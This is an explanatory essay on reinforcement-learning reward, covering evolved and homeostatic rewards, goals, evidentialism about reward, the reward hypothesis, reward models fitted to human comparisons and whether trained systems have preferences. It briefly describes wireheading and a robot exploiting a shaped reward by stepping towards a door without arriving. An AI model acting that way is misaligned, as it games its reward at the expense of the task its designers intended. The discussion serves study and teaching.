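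| Condition of the creature | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward function that produced the highest fitness gave a hungry creature 0.04 less reward when it was also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Its two rewards for a fed creature mattered less because the creature was rarely in that state. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. Under some other reward functions, the creatures were thirsty far less often but did not eat enough.

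Given unlimited time, a Q-learner rewarded only for being fed should learn that water makes eating possible, but in a limited lifetime it does better if it is also penalized for thirst from the start. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on what is good for it.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was in two boxes, and the creature could eat it only in the step after it opened a closed box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the creature's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry creature slightly more reward while a box was half open. Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. An observer might call them curious. Opening boxes was not a conditioned reinforcer, because they did it before it had ever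 brought them food.

The experimenters chose the fitness function in both cases, but evolution can work without one. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function, learns from it, and eventually dies of old age or hunger. The simulation doesn't use a central score to select which agents reproduce, so a reward function spreads if the agents that carry it live long enough to pass it on.

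Evolution can therefore turn a means into an end. Drinking water was only a means to fitness, but avoiding thirst became rewarding in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that evolved reward functions often include means as well as ends because this speeds up learning, and that doing the same in hand-written reward functions has led to unintended behaviour. This explains how a species gains a new final preference. But within one creature's life the reward function never changes, and learning adds only values for things that lead to reward.

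People also seem to acquire final preferences much faster than such preferences could evolve. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, give the examples of solving Sudoku puzzles and finishing races, which take a lot of effort and have little to do with survival. A defender of evolved rewards can reply that we inherited a general liking for mastering things, and that Sudoku satisfies it. This is plausible for Sudoku but less so for supporting a football club, because a supporter would not usually switch to another club that offered more excitement and better company.

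### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

Physiologists have a more specific proposal for food, water and warmth. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain levels, called setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive, D, as its overall distance from these setpoints:

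D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants that control how steeply drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity, drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose a snack always supplies two units of energy.

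| Deficit before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same snack is worth more to a hungrier animal and becomes a punishment once the animal is full. Its reward also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal with an energy deficit of 5 also has a water deficit of 5, the snack lowers its drive from about 35.4 to 26.6, so the reward is about 8.8 instead of 16. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

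They also prove that an animal maximising these rewards keeps itself as close to its setpoints as it can, provided it discounts future rewards. Suppose an animal with a deficit of 3 can either eat three units now and lose them a step later, or lose three units now and eat them a step later. Both plans end with a deficit of 3, and without discounting both total 0, because the gains and losses of drive cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating first totals 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, while going hungry first totals −27 + 24.3 = −2.7. The animal therefore eats first, which keeps its deficit smaller between the two steps.

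This approach also helps with the old charge of circularity, because we can measure an animal's temperature or blood sugar without watching what it works for. Meehl's reply required a reinforcer to have already worked in another task, whereas Keramati and Gutkin try to predict which events will reinforce, and by how much.

Clark Hull proposed an older version of the theory in the 1940s, but it had trouble explaining why animals work for things that meet no need. Hungry rats, for example, drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Conversely, food injected into a vein meets a need but is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce the deficit, and calculates reward from that estimate. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes as if it will reduce the deficit, while injected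 food is not rewarding because the animal never tastes it.

An earlier experiment fits this answer. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped when they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst. When other groups received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Taste therefore seems to control what an animal learns to do, while the total amount of water controls when it has had enough.

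The formula can also explain why salt water became attractive to rats short of sodium, because the same intake can raise drive in one condition and lower it in another. The link between the taste of salt and the need for sodium would still have to be innate.

The theory is weaker on overeating. Keramati and Gutkin explain why animals go on eating rich food when they are full by adding a bonus, T, that does not depend on drive. Simulated animals with this bonus settle above their setpoint, as intended. But if any craving can have its own bonus, the theory no longer predicts from the state of the body what an animal will find rewarding.

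For the same reason, it explains little about new final preferences. Learning can make a light or a banknote attractive as a predictor of reduced drive, but it does not change the setpoints. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that homeostatic theories ultimately rely on evolution to explain where setpoints come from. We could suppose the football supporter has a setpoint for his club's league position, but then we would need to explain how he got it.

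### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield accept that people acquire new setpoints, and they think that these can be goals such as professional status or financial security. Reward is then progress, the amount by which the distance to the goal has shrunk since the last step:

R = (previous distance to the goal) − (current distance to the goal)

They describe a schoolgirl choosing a career. A model-based learner would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. On their account, she first decides to become a lawyer, and this goal then makes outcomes such as a good exam result or a place at law school rewarding. The same event can reward one person and disappoint another with a different goal. A four-hour marathon delights a runner who hoped for 4:15 but annoys one who hoped for 3:45.

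Molinaro and Collins report that people can immediately treat a new and otherwise neutral outcome as a reward, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal. The outcome does not seem to need pairing with another reinforcer. A behaviourist could answer that signs of success have come before praise and money since childhood, so the neutral outcome gets its power to reinforce from them. That may be part of the explanation, but the person's goal still determines what counts as a sign of success.

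In another experiment, Juechems and colleagues had volunteers fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. The volunteers considered both the size of each offer and the imbalance in their zoo, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex varied with how much each choice corrected the imbalance. This suggests that the brain tracks progress towards balance. It is weaker evidence that progress is the reward itself, because someone who cared only about the money would also have kept the numbers even.

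Juechems and Summerfield accept that goals don't explain all behaviour, such as buying shoes on impulse or taking an extra bite of dessert when full. They also acknowledge the main difficulty with treating reward as progress towards a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because reaching it brings reward. If reward is progress towards the goal, it can't also explain why the agent has that goal.

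One possible answer is that simple needs give rise to more complex goals: someone needs food, so she wants an income, so she wants to be a lawyer. Molinaro and Collins similarly treat choosing a goal as a decision based on expected value, which is learned from experience, planning or other people. Someone might decide to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it buys. But medicine is then only a means to those comforts, so she should lose interest in it if she inherits a fortune, and many doctors would not.

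People also pick up goals from friends and advertisements, which could produce ends as well as means. However, we copy some people and ignore others, and if we choose whom to copy because we want approval, the new goal again looks like a means. Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people arrive at their goals and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Later work has not settled the question. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, explain how a goal shapes the way an agent divides up its experience, but they take the goal as given. *Subjective functions* (2025) does address where goals come from, by looking for a way to derive objectives from the agent itself.

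An arbitrary final preference is not absurd. Someone might toss a coin to decide which of two mountains to climb, train for a year, and by then care only about the chosen mountain. But on this view, the goal comes first and makes certain events rewarding, so a history of reward could strengthen the climber's commitment but could not be the source of the goal.

### The dilemma

In his May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx traces these difficulties to two demands on reward. Reward has to drive learning, so it should be a simple signal that a brain can produce without prior learning. It is also supposed to be what the agent ultimately aims at, so it should be something that could matter to us for its own sake.

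Innate reward signals of the kind evolution provides can drive learning. But if they are also our goals, science and love are only ways of producing more of the signals that food and sex produce. Philosophers have long raised similar objections to hedonism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure. The best possible life would also be one spent pressing a button that triggers the signal. Pressing such a button is a form of wireheading, which means acting on the reward signal itself instead of on what the signal was meant to track. Olds and Milner found in 1954 that rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. But people who notice themselves doing something similar, such as compulsively scrolling on a phone, often regard it as a fault and can sometimes stop.

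Acquired goals, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing one's children flourish, have the opposite problem. They are worth aiming at, but acquiring one looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target to improve towards. If that target is another acquired goal, we have to ask where that one came from. A proof is also so unlike a calorie that it is hard to see how both could play the same simple role in updating learned values.

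### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind learns from the reward signal but aims at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. The signal is evidence about basic value, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. We use the light to judge the distance, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina.

In the standard algorithm, the reward r both corrects the learned values and defines what those values estimate. De Font-Reaulx gives the second role to an unknown parameter, θ, which fixes how much basic value each action has. The agent never observes θ, but it has beliefs about θ and updates them by Bayes' rule when a signal arrives. It then chooses the action with the highest expected basic value.

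Suppose someone is unsure whether doughnuts have a basic value of +1 or −1 and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. A pleasant sweet taste is four times as likely if doughnuts are good. After one bite, she raises the probability that they are good to 0.8, and their expected value becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Then she reads on the label that the doughnut has 600 calories. If a count that high is four times as likely when doughnuts are bad, the probability falls back to 0.5 and the expected value to 0. She wants the doughnut less, although she has received no new reward signal. A plain Q-learner could not respond to the label in this way.

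Now suppose she learns that an electrode in her brain caused the pleasant taste. The electrode would have produced it whether doughnuts were good or bad, so the taste is no longer evidence and the probability stays at 0.5. A rational agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead, because wireheading would only give it misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve. De Font-Reaulx compares such a signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works.

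This protection depends on the agent understanding where the signal comes from. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can also learn from the signals without Bayes' rule, using ordinary temporal-difference learning. Its estimates will still approach the correct values if the signals are right on average, as when signals of 0.5 and 1.5 average out to a true value of 1. But this simpler agent cannot discount the electrode's signals, so it would learn to value whatever switched the electrode on.

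The method fails for both kinds of agent if the signals mislead systematically and the agent doesn't know it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mind that aims at healthy eating but gets its signals from sugar. More experience won't help, because every sweet meal repeats the error. Saccharin misleads the rat in a similar way. Human addiction is harder to explain this way, since many addicts know what the drug does to them and still crave it. An evidentialist can reply that an optical illusion also persists after we have measured the lines. But we usually stop acting on the illusion, so human minds must be rather imperfect examples of the theory.

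Another question is what the signals are evidence of. An object's distance is a fact about the world, but it is much less clear that anything in the world corresponds to basic value. De Font-Reaulx says he isn't committed to its existence. Basic value is whatever quantity in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and argues that we can explain all of Kurt's behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist.

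That may be enough to explain Kurt, but not to call his signals accurate or misleading, since that requires a correct answer for them to match. Without one, we can't say that the sugar-loving mind is aiming at health and getting bad evidence, rather than simply aiming at sugar. The best evidence that it is aiming at health would be how it reacts to information. If it loses interest in sweet food on learning that the food is harmful, it was treating sweetness as a sign of something else. This resembles the devaluation test, except that information alone has to change the choice.

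The theory is unusual in that, strictly speaking, it allows no new final preferences. Every motivation aims at the same basic value, and only the estimates of what has it change. A mathematician who comes to care about a conjecture has come to estimate that a proof would have a great deal of basic value. This avoids the regress, since the target was there from the start. It is also different from wanting the proof for the signals it will bring. If she wanted it for the signals, she should be just as happy with a drug that produced them and left the conjecture unproved. On the evidential view, she can turn the drug down. The theory has yet to explain how signals from sweet food and warm beds could have been evidence about proofs. Signals from curiosity would be more relevant, and the box-opening creatures suggest how those might evolve.

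None of this happens in an ordinary robot. When the rubbish robot's algorithm receives +1 for a can, nothing in the robot represents a further quantity that the +1 might measure incorrectly. An engineer could build a robot that treats each reward as evidence about something else, and de Font-Reaulx cites similar proposals. But the engineer would still have to decide what the rewards were evidence of.

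## Can every preference be written as a reward, and whose preference is it?

The engineer who wrote +1 for each can wanted a tidy office and tried to express that wish in a form an algorithm could use. Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal-difference learning, proposed that any goal can be expressed this way. His reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time.

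### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues including Sutton went beyond the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express, and made a bolder claim about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing a goal. They argue that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all help an agent maximise reward, and that even a trivial reward could produce them in a rich enough world. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools for quarrying and found a company.

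The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It developed openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The paper acknowledges that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. It makes the stronger claim that the abilities would arise without anyone rewarding them individually.

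TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues' thesis is too vague to mean much and that they repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or imitation, and sees a large overlap between the thesis and radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this comparison, and answer that a reinforcement learner can build and use internal states, unlike animals as Skinner described them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to expressing reward as a single number. Silver and colleagues say that one number can combine several objectives by weighting them, and they regard methods that keep the objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

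The thesis is so vague that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it, since almost any useful ability would help an agent collect pebbles. Language models have since learned to write and translate largely by predicting human text, before anyone rewarded them. These abilities can therefore arise without reward, though reward might still have been enough to produce them. The thesis also settles less about preferences than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues say they are describing the problem an agent has to solve, not the agent's nature, and they note that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal.

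### Five conditions on a preference

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, the sequences of everything an agent observes and does. Since the results of an action often depend on chance, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. They proved that some reward function reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

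| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C |
| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A among its prizes to the same lottery with B in A's place |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |
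| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step |

The first four conditions guarantee that we can give every history a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises utility. But working out that reward might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes this need, because it lets us build utility up one step at a time:

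u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) is a discount factor. This is the sum from temporal-difference learning, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the agent's latest experience.

### Which conditions are doubtful for people?

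Completeness is doubtful because some things seem impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, gives the examples of happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman cannot choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for nurses should decide it, but it probably would not. A reward function must give both careers a number, so it must rank them or treat them as equal.

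Independence fails in a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Yet the second choice is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million taken away from both options, so no set of utilities fits both answers. (Ordinary caution about money is no problem, since a fifth million can simply have less utility than the first.)

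Firm limits violate the same condition. Suppose a courier company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that its robot averages no more than two collisions a day. A slow robot delivers 10 parcels with one collision, and a fast one delivers 20 with three, so the company prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot works. The slow robot averages 5 parcels and half a collision, and the fast one averages 10 parcels and one and a half collisions. Both are now within the limit, so the company prefers the fast one. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

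Ordinary preferences violate the fifth condition more often than the others. Someone may want pasta for dinner if she had curry for lunch, and curry if she had pasta. Her lunch reverses her preference between dinners, but the condition allows an earlier step only to weaken a preference. Similarly, whether I would rather give you £10 or keep it depends on whether I promised it to you last week.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair answer to the Allais choices for people who would take one of them back on reflection, but some people would not. It doesn't apply to the dinners or the promise, because wanting variety or keeping one's word is not a mistake.

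A better answer to those cases is to include the relevant part of the past in the present situation. If "had curry for lunch" is part of what the designer observes at dinner time, a reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues use the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variation in its total. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it strongly dislikes variation, it should choose whichever number it did not get, so that its total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first number. This remedy preserves the reward hypothesis, but the more of the past the situation has to include, the less the reward resembles a simple score for what has just happened.

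### Keeping to one side

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no such reward can express, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They represented what the designer wants as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward function would give every acceptable policy a higher total reward than every unacceptable one.

Suppose a robot passes through corridor A and then corridor B, meeting people in both. Its designer does not mind which side it keeps to, as long as the side is the same in both corridors. "Always left" and "always right" are acceptable, and the two mixed policies are not. The reward can depend only on the corridor and the side.

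Suppose the designer gives 6 for left and 4 for right in corridor A, and 4 for left and 6 for right in corridor B. Each acceptable policy, left in both corridors or right in both, earns 10, but going left in A and right in B earns 12. Changing the numbers won't help, because the two acceptable policies together collect each of the four rewards exactly once, and so do the two mixed policies. Both pairs therefore have the same total. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the mixed policies earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

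The result doesn't rely on this simple addition. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from every state, then left and right must be equally good in each corridor. A robot can choose either side in each corridor without losing reward, so the mixed policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states, as with the curry and the pasta. They also give an example closer to the corridors, in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

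In terms of the five conditions, the robot's choice in corridor A reverses its designer's preference in corridor B. The same remedy applies. If the robot's state in corridor B records which side it took in corridor A, the designer can reward matching choices directly.

Some other tasks can be written as rewards if the acceptable policies need not be equally good. Suppose the designer objects only to "always right". No reward makes the other three policies equal and better than that one, but a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right gives them totals of 2, 1 and 1, compared with 0 for "always right". Even with this looser requirement, no reward works for the robot that must keep to one side, because its two acceptable policies can't both beat the two mixed ones.

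Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in very small environments, most with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting some of the tasks were impossible to express as a reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments and none that works in both, so a designer may need to know which environment the robot will operate in.

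Reward also cannot capture a wish about what a robot would do in a situation that never occurs. Suppose a designer wants a robot to take the stairs in a fire, and the building never burns. Two robots that differ only in what they would do in a fire will have identical histories and earn identical rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such wishes by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories the policies produce. That is reasonable for someone who cares about results, but much of what we mean by saying that a person has a preference concerns what she would do in circumstances that never arise.

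### What does a reward of 7 mean?

Even when a suitable reward function exists, it is not unique. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of histories unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this to language, where two sentences can differ in form but have the same meaning. They treat reward as the form and a ranking of policies as its meaning.

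The comparison helps explain when a designer can safely change a reward. The earlier robot, which earned +1 for every step towards a door, did best by never arriving. If each step back earns −1, going back and forth earns nothing. Without discounting, the total for the steps then depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. The designer can therefore add these rewards to a task that already rewards arriving, and they will guide the robot without changing which policy is best. Abel and Ho describe this as a change of form that preserves meaning.

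They also list alternatives to ordinary reward, including firm limits, strict priorities among goals and logical formulas that specify the order of events. Several can express tasks that a Markov reward can't, though some are harder to compute with. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* had already urged researchers to remain open to such alternatives, because choosing a reward function commits them to all five conditions whether or not these suit the goal. This criticism seems right, and it is milder than the word "dogma" implies. The paper claims only that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what we are willing to count as a goal, not that the hypothesis is false.

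### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Sometimes a designer knows what she wants but can't write it as a rule. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two language models. Neither poem is the correct answer, but a reader can say which she likes better. Engineers collect many such comparisons and train a separate network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. The score then serves as the reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips this way, using people's choices between short video clips.

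The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

r(A) is the score of output A, and P(A over B) is the probability that a person will choose A over B. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose both poems start with a score of 0 and a reader picks the first. With a step size of 1, the scores change exactly as the numbers for the lever and the cord did in the policy-gradient example, and the predicted probability of that choice rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. Here, a person's choice takes the place of the reward.

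If 80 out of 100 readers prefer the first poem to the second, their scores end up about 1.39 apart, which gives a probability of 0.8. If 80 per cent also prefer the second poem to a third, the scores of the first and third are about 2.77 apart. The model then predicts that 94 per cent of readers would choose the first over the third, although nobody has compared them.

This prediction assumes that the readers' choices fit on a single scale, and they may not. Suppose a third of readers rank three poems A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle, even though each reader's are transitive. The formula can do no better than give all three poems the same score.

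A score also hides how people disagree. The gap would be 1.39 whether every reader picked the first poem four times out of five, or 80 readers loved it and 20 hated it. In the second case, no actual reader has the preference that the reward represents. Lambert adds that people's preferences drift over a long series of comparisons, and that how the options appear on the screen affects their choices. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem offers some justification for turning preferences into numbers, but it applies to a single agent whose preferences meet its conditions, and a crowd of paid raters is not a single agent.

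### The designer's preference and the learner's

In all the examples from the courier company to the poems, the preference belonged to somebody other than the learner. Abel and colleagues (2021) make this explicit with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and looks for a reward function that would lead a learner, Bob, to perform it. Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for an agent that maximises a reward representing its own preferences, and then extend it to a designer who has the preferences and sends the rewards to a separate learner. The same mathematics covers both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the preferences belong to the learner or the designer.

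Even if a reward function expresses Alice's preference exactly, it doesn't follow that Bob will acquire that preference by training on it. That conclusion requires two further claims, one of which is that training will find the policy Alice ranks highest. It may not, and Abel and colleagues explicitly leave aside how reward shapes learning. The rubbish robot that never tried the door kept picking up single cans, although the heap ranked higher under its reward function.

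The theorems do not establish the other claim, that a policy which satisfies Alice must use a ranking like hers. Suppose Alice prefers a tidy office to an untidy one, and two robots tidy it equally well. One predicts the results of its actions and chooses those that lead to a tidy office. The other follows a long table that specifies a movement for every situation it will meet. If the robots' histories are the same, their policies are equally good under the theorems. Only the first robot has anything that ranks tidy offices above untidy ones, so the theorems do not capture the difference between having a preference and merely showing a pattern of choices. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points to a related gap in the field, which has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent.

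We can't infer a preference from behaviour. A reward function that gives +1 for staying put fits the behaviour of a stone, which has no preferences. A robot that earns the same reward on either side of a corridor may settle by chance into always keeping left, even though its reward function doesn't favour that side.

Animal trainers would recognize the distinction between Alice and Bob. The experimenter wants the rat to press the lever, and a well-trained rat does, but the rat wants the food, if it wants anything. So a moderately trained rat presses less once the pellets disgust it, even though the experimenter still wants it to press.

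## Does a system trained by reward have preferences or desires?

A stone has no preferences, but a rat that works less for food it has come to dislike probably does. Whether a trained robot has preferences or desires depends on what they require. Some philosophers require only something inside the robot that ranks its options. Others also require a certain history, a certain way of learning, or the capacity to feel.

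### Preferences without beliefs

We normally explain an action by a desire and a belief together. Wanting a snack will not send anyone to the pantry unless she thinks there is food in it. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that the two can come apart, and that something like preference could have evolved before anything like belief. He relies on the simplest algorithms of reinforcement learning:

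1. A preference is a state that ranks the available actions, given what a creature detects about the world and its own needs.
2. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learner, ranks its actions in each state by the reward it expects from them.
3. A model-free learner has no model of the world, and so nothing like a belief.
4. Therefore a system can have preferences without beliefs.

Spurrett does not claim that preferences actually came first. The fact that the two now work together does not rule this out, since one useful invention can precede its partner. For example, someone patented a way of storing food in tins more than four decades before general-purpose tin openers existed.

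The third premise is the easiest to doubt. The rubbish robot's ranking depends on whether it is in the corridor and whether its battery is low, and registering a low battery sounds like believing that the battery is low. Spurrett answers that a belief-like state has to be usable when the thing it is about is absent. A man in his kitchen can believe that his bicycle is in the shed and use that belief to plan a trip or answer a question. The robot detects the corridor only while it is there, and the detection merely selects a row of numbers. If that were a belief, a cockroach would have one whenever a puff of air on its head made it run.

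Spurrett is more worried about what the term "model-free" leaves out. A chess program may have no model in the technical sense and still receive the exact position of every piece as its state. Someone else has already solved the problem of telling a bishop from a pawn, which an animal would have to do by sight. Many reinforcement learners also have no body. Minds evolved in bodies, and that could affect which simple forms of mind were possible. He therefore adds an argument that starts from bodies instead of algorithms.

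Animals use the same limbs for many activities. A separate appendage for each activity would make the body enormous and leave most of its parts idle most of the time. But a dog cannot walk and scratch at once, so when activities conflict, something has to settle which one the animal does. In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington gave the name "final common path" to the last point in the nervous system where such a conflict can be settled. Fixed rules could settle it, but comparing the value of the options would often work better. Brains seem to make this comparison at least for eye movements. Cells that represent a possible target for the eyes are more active when the animal has learned to expect more reward from looking there.

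Together, the two arguments make a good case that ranking can be useful without a model of the world. They also distinguish a Q-learner from a system that merely has a pattern of choices. Suppose the rubbish robot values going through the door at 1.35 and picking up the single can at 0.875. An engineer switches learning off, keeps only the best action for each state and deletes the numbers. The robot behaves as before until someone locks the door. The original robot would then pick up the can instead, but the altered one has no record of a second choice.

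A Q-learner ranks actions rather than their outcomes, so it can't use new information about an outcome until it has tried the action again. Spurrett's premises are about this weaker kind of preference, and most of the dispute is about what more a machine needs to count as having preferences or desires.

### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske's account depends on a system's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he held that behaviour is an action only if a thought governs it, and he explained how learning could bring this about. In his example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it occurs with red pellets. If it had occurred with gravel instead, the bird would not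 have learned to peck in response to it. Dretske concluded that the state had come to represent red pellets, and that this meaning helps to explain why the bird pecks.

A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that varies with the season. Dretske counted neither as an agent, because an engineer or evolution connected the internal state to its effect. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection's origin should matter if the finished connection is the same.

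One reason to require learning for agency is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. A better reason is that an agent should be partly independent of what its designer knew. The thermostat's wiring reflects an engineer's knowledge of heating, while the bird discovered for itself that the pellets were good to eat. Butlin accepts the learning requirement but doesn't claim to have fully justified it. A trained robot is an awkward case because it may discover the way to the heap on its own, but its designer decided that cans are worth +1.

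Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions even though it does not pursue anything.

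The image classifier AlexNet does not learn to produce one output for the sake of another, because its answer does not affect which picture comes next and training compares each answer only with the correct label. By contrast, a reinforcement learner's output changes its next input, and its algorithm credits actions that make later rewards possible. On Butlin's view, a system is an agent, and has goals, if its behaviour comes from learning that is sensitive to such later effects and tends to increase some kind of feedback over a whole run.

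| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns the correct label for each picture | No |
| Learner choosing among slot machines | Learns which machine pays best, in a situation its choices never change | Generally not |
| Planner with a ready-made model | Works out the best route but learns nothing | No |
| Monte Carlo control | Averages the total reward that followed each action over many complete runs | Yes |
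| Q-learner | Passes credit for reward back to earlier actions | Yes |
| R-Max | Learns what each action leads to and what is rewarding, then looks several steps ahead | Yes |
| Imitator of a trained agent | Learns from examples which action the agent takes in each state | No |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Learns which word comes next | No |

Nexi, the robot that learned to throw a tantrum, would apparently fail this test, because with TAMER the trainer does the thinking ahead. The robot seems to have no goal in Butlin's sense.

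Butlin models goals on biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Training also preserves some features of a system because of their effects, but that alone does not give those features a function. A gas leak may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning them is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating natural selection and learning from feedback as two special processes that do give rise to functions. A heart has a function but no goal, because only whole systems that have learned to exploit the effects of their own outputs can have goals.

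Because goals depend on history, a robot keeps its goals after its engineers switch learning off. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would have no goals at first. The imitator in the table also has no goals, even if it makes every choice the original would make, because its own learning was not sensitive to later effects.

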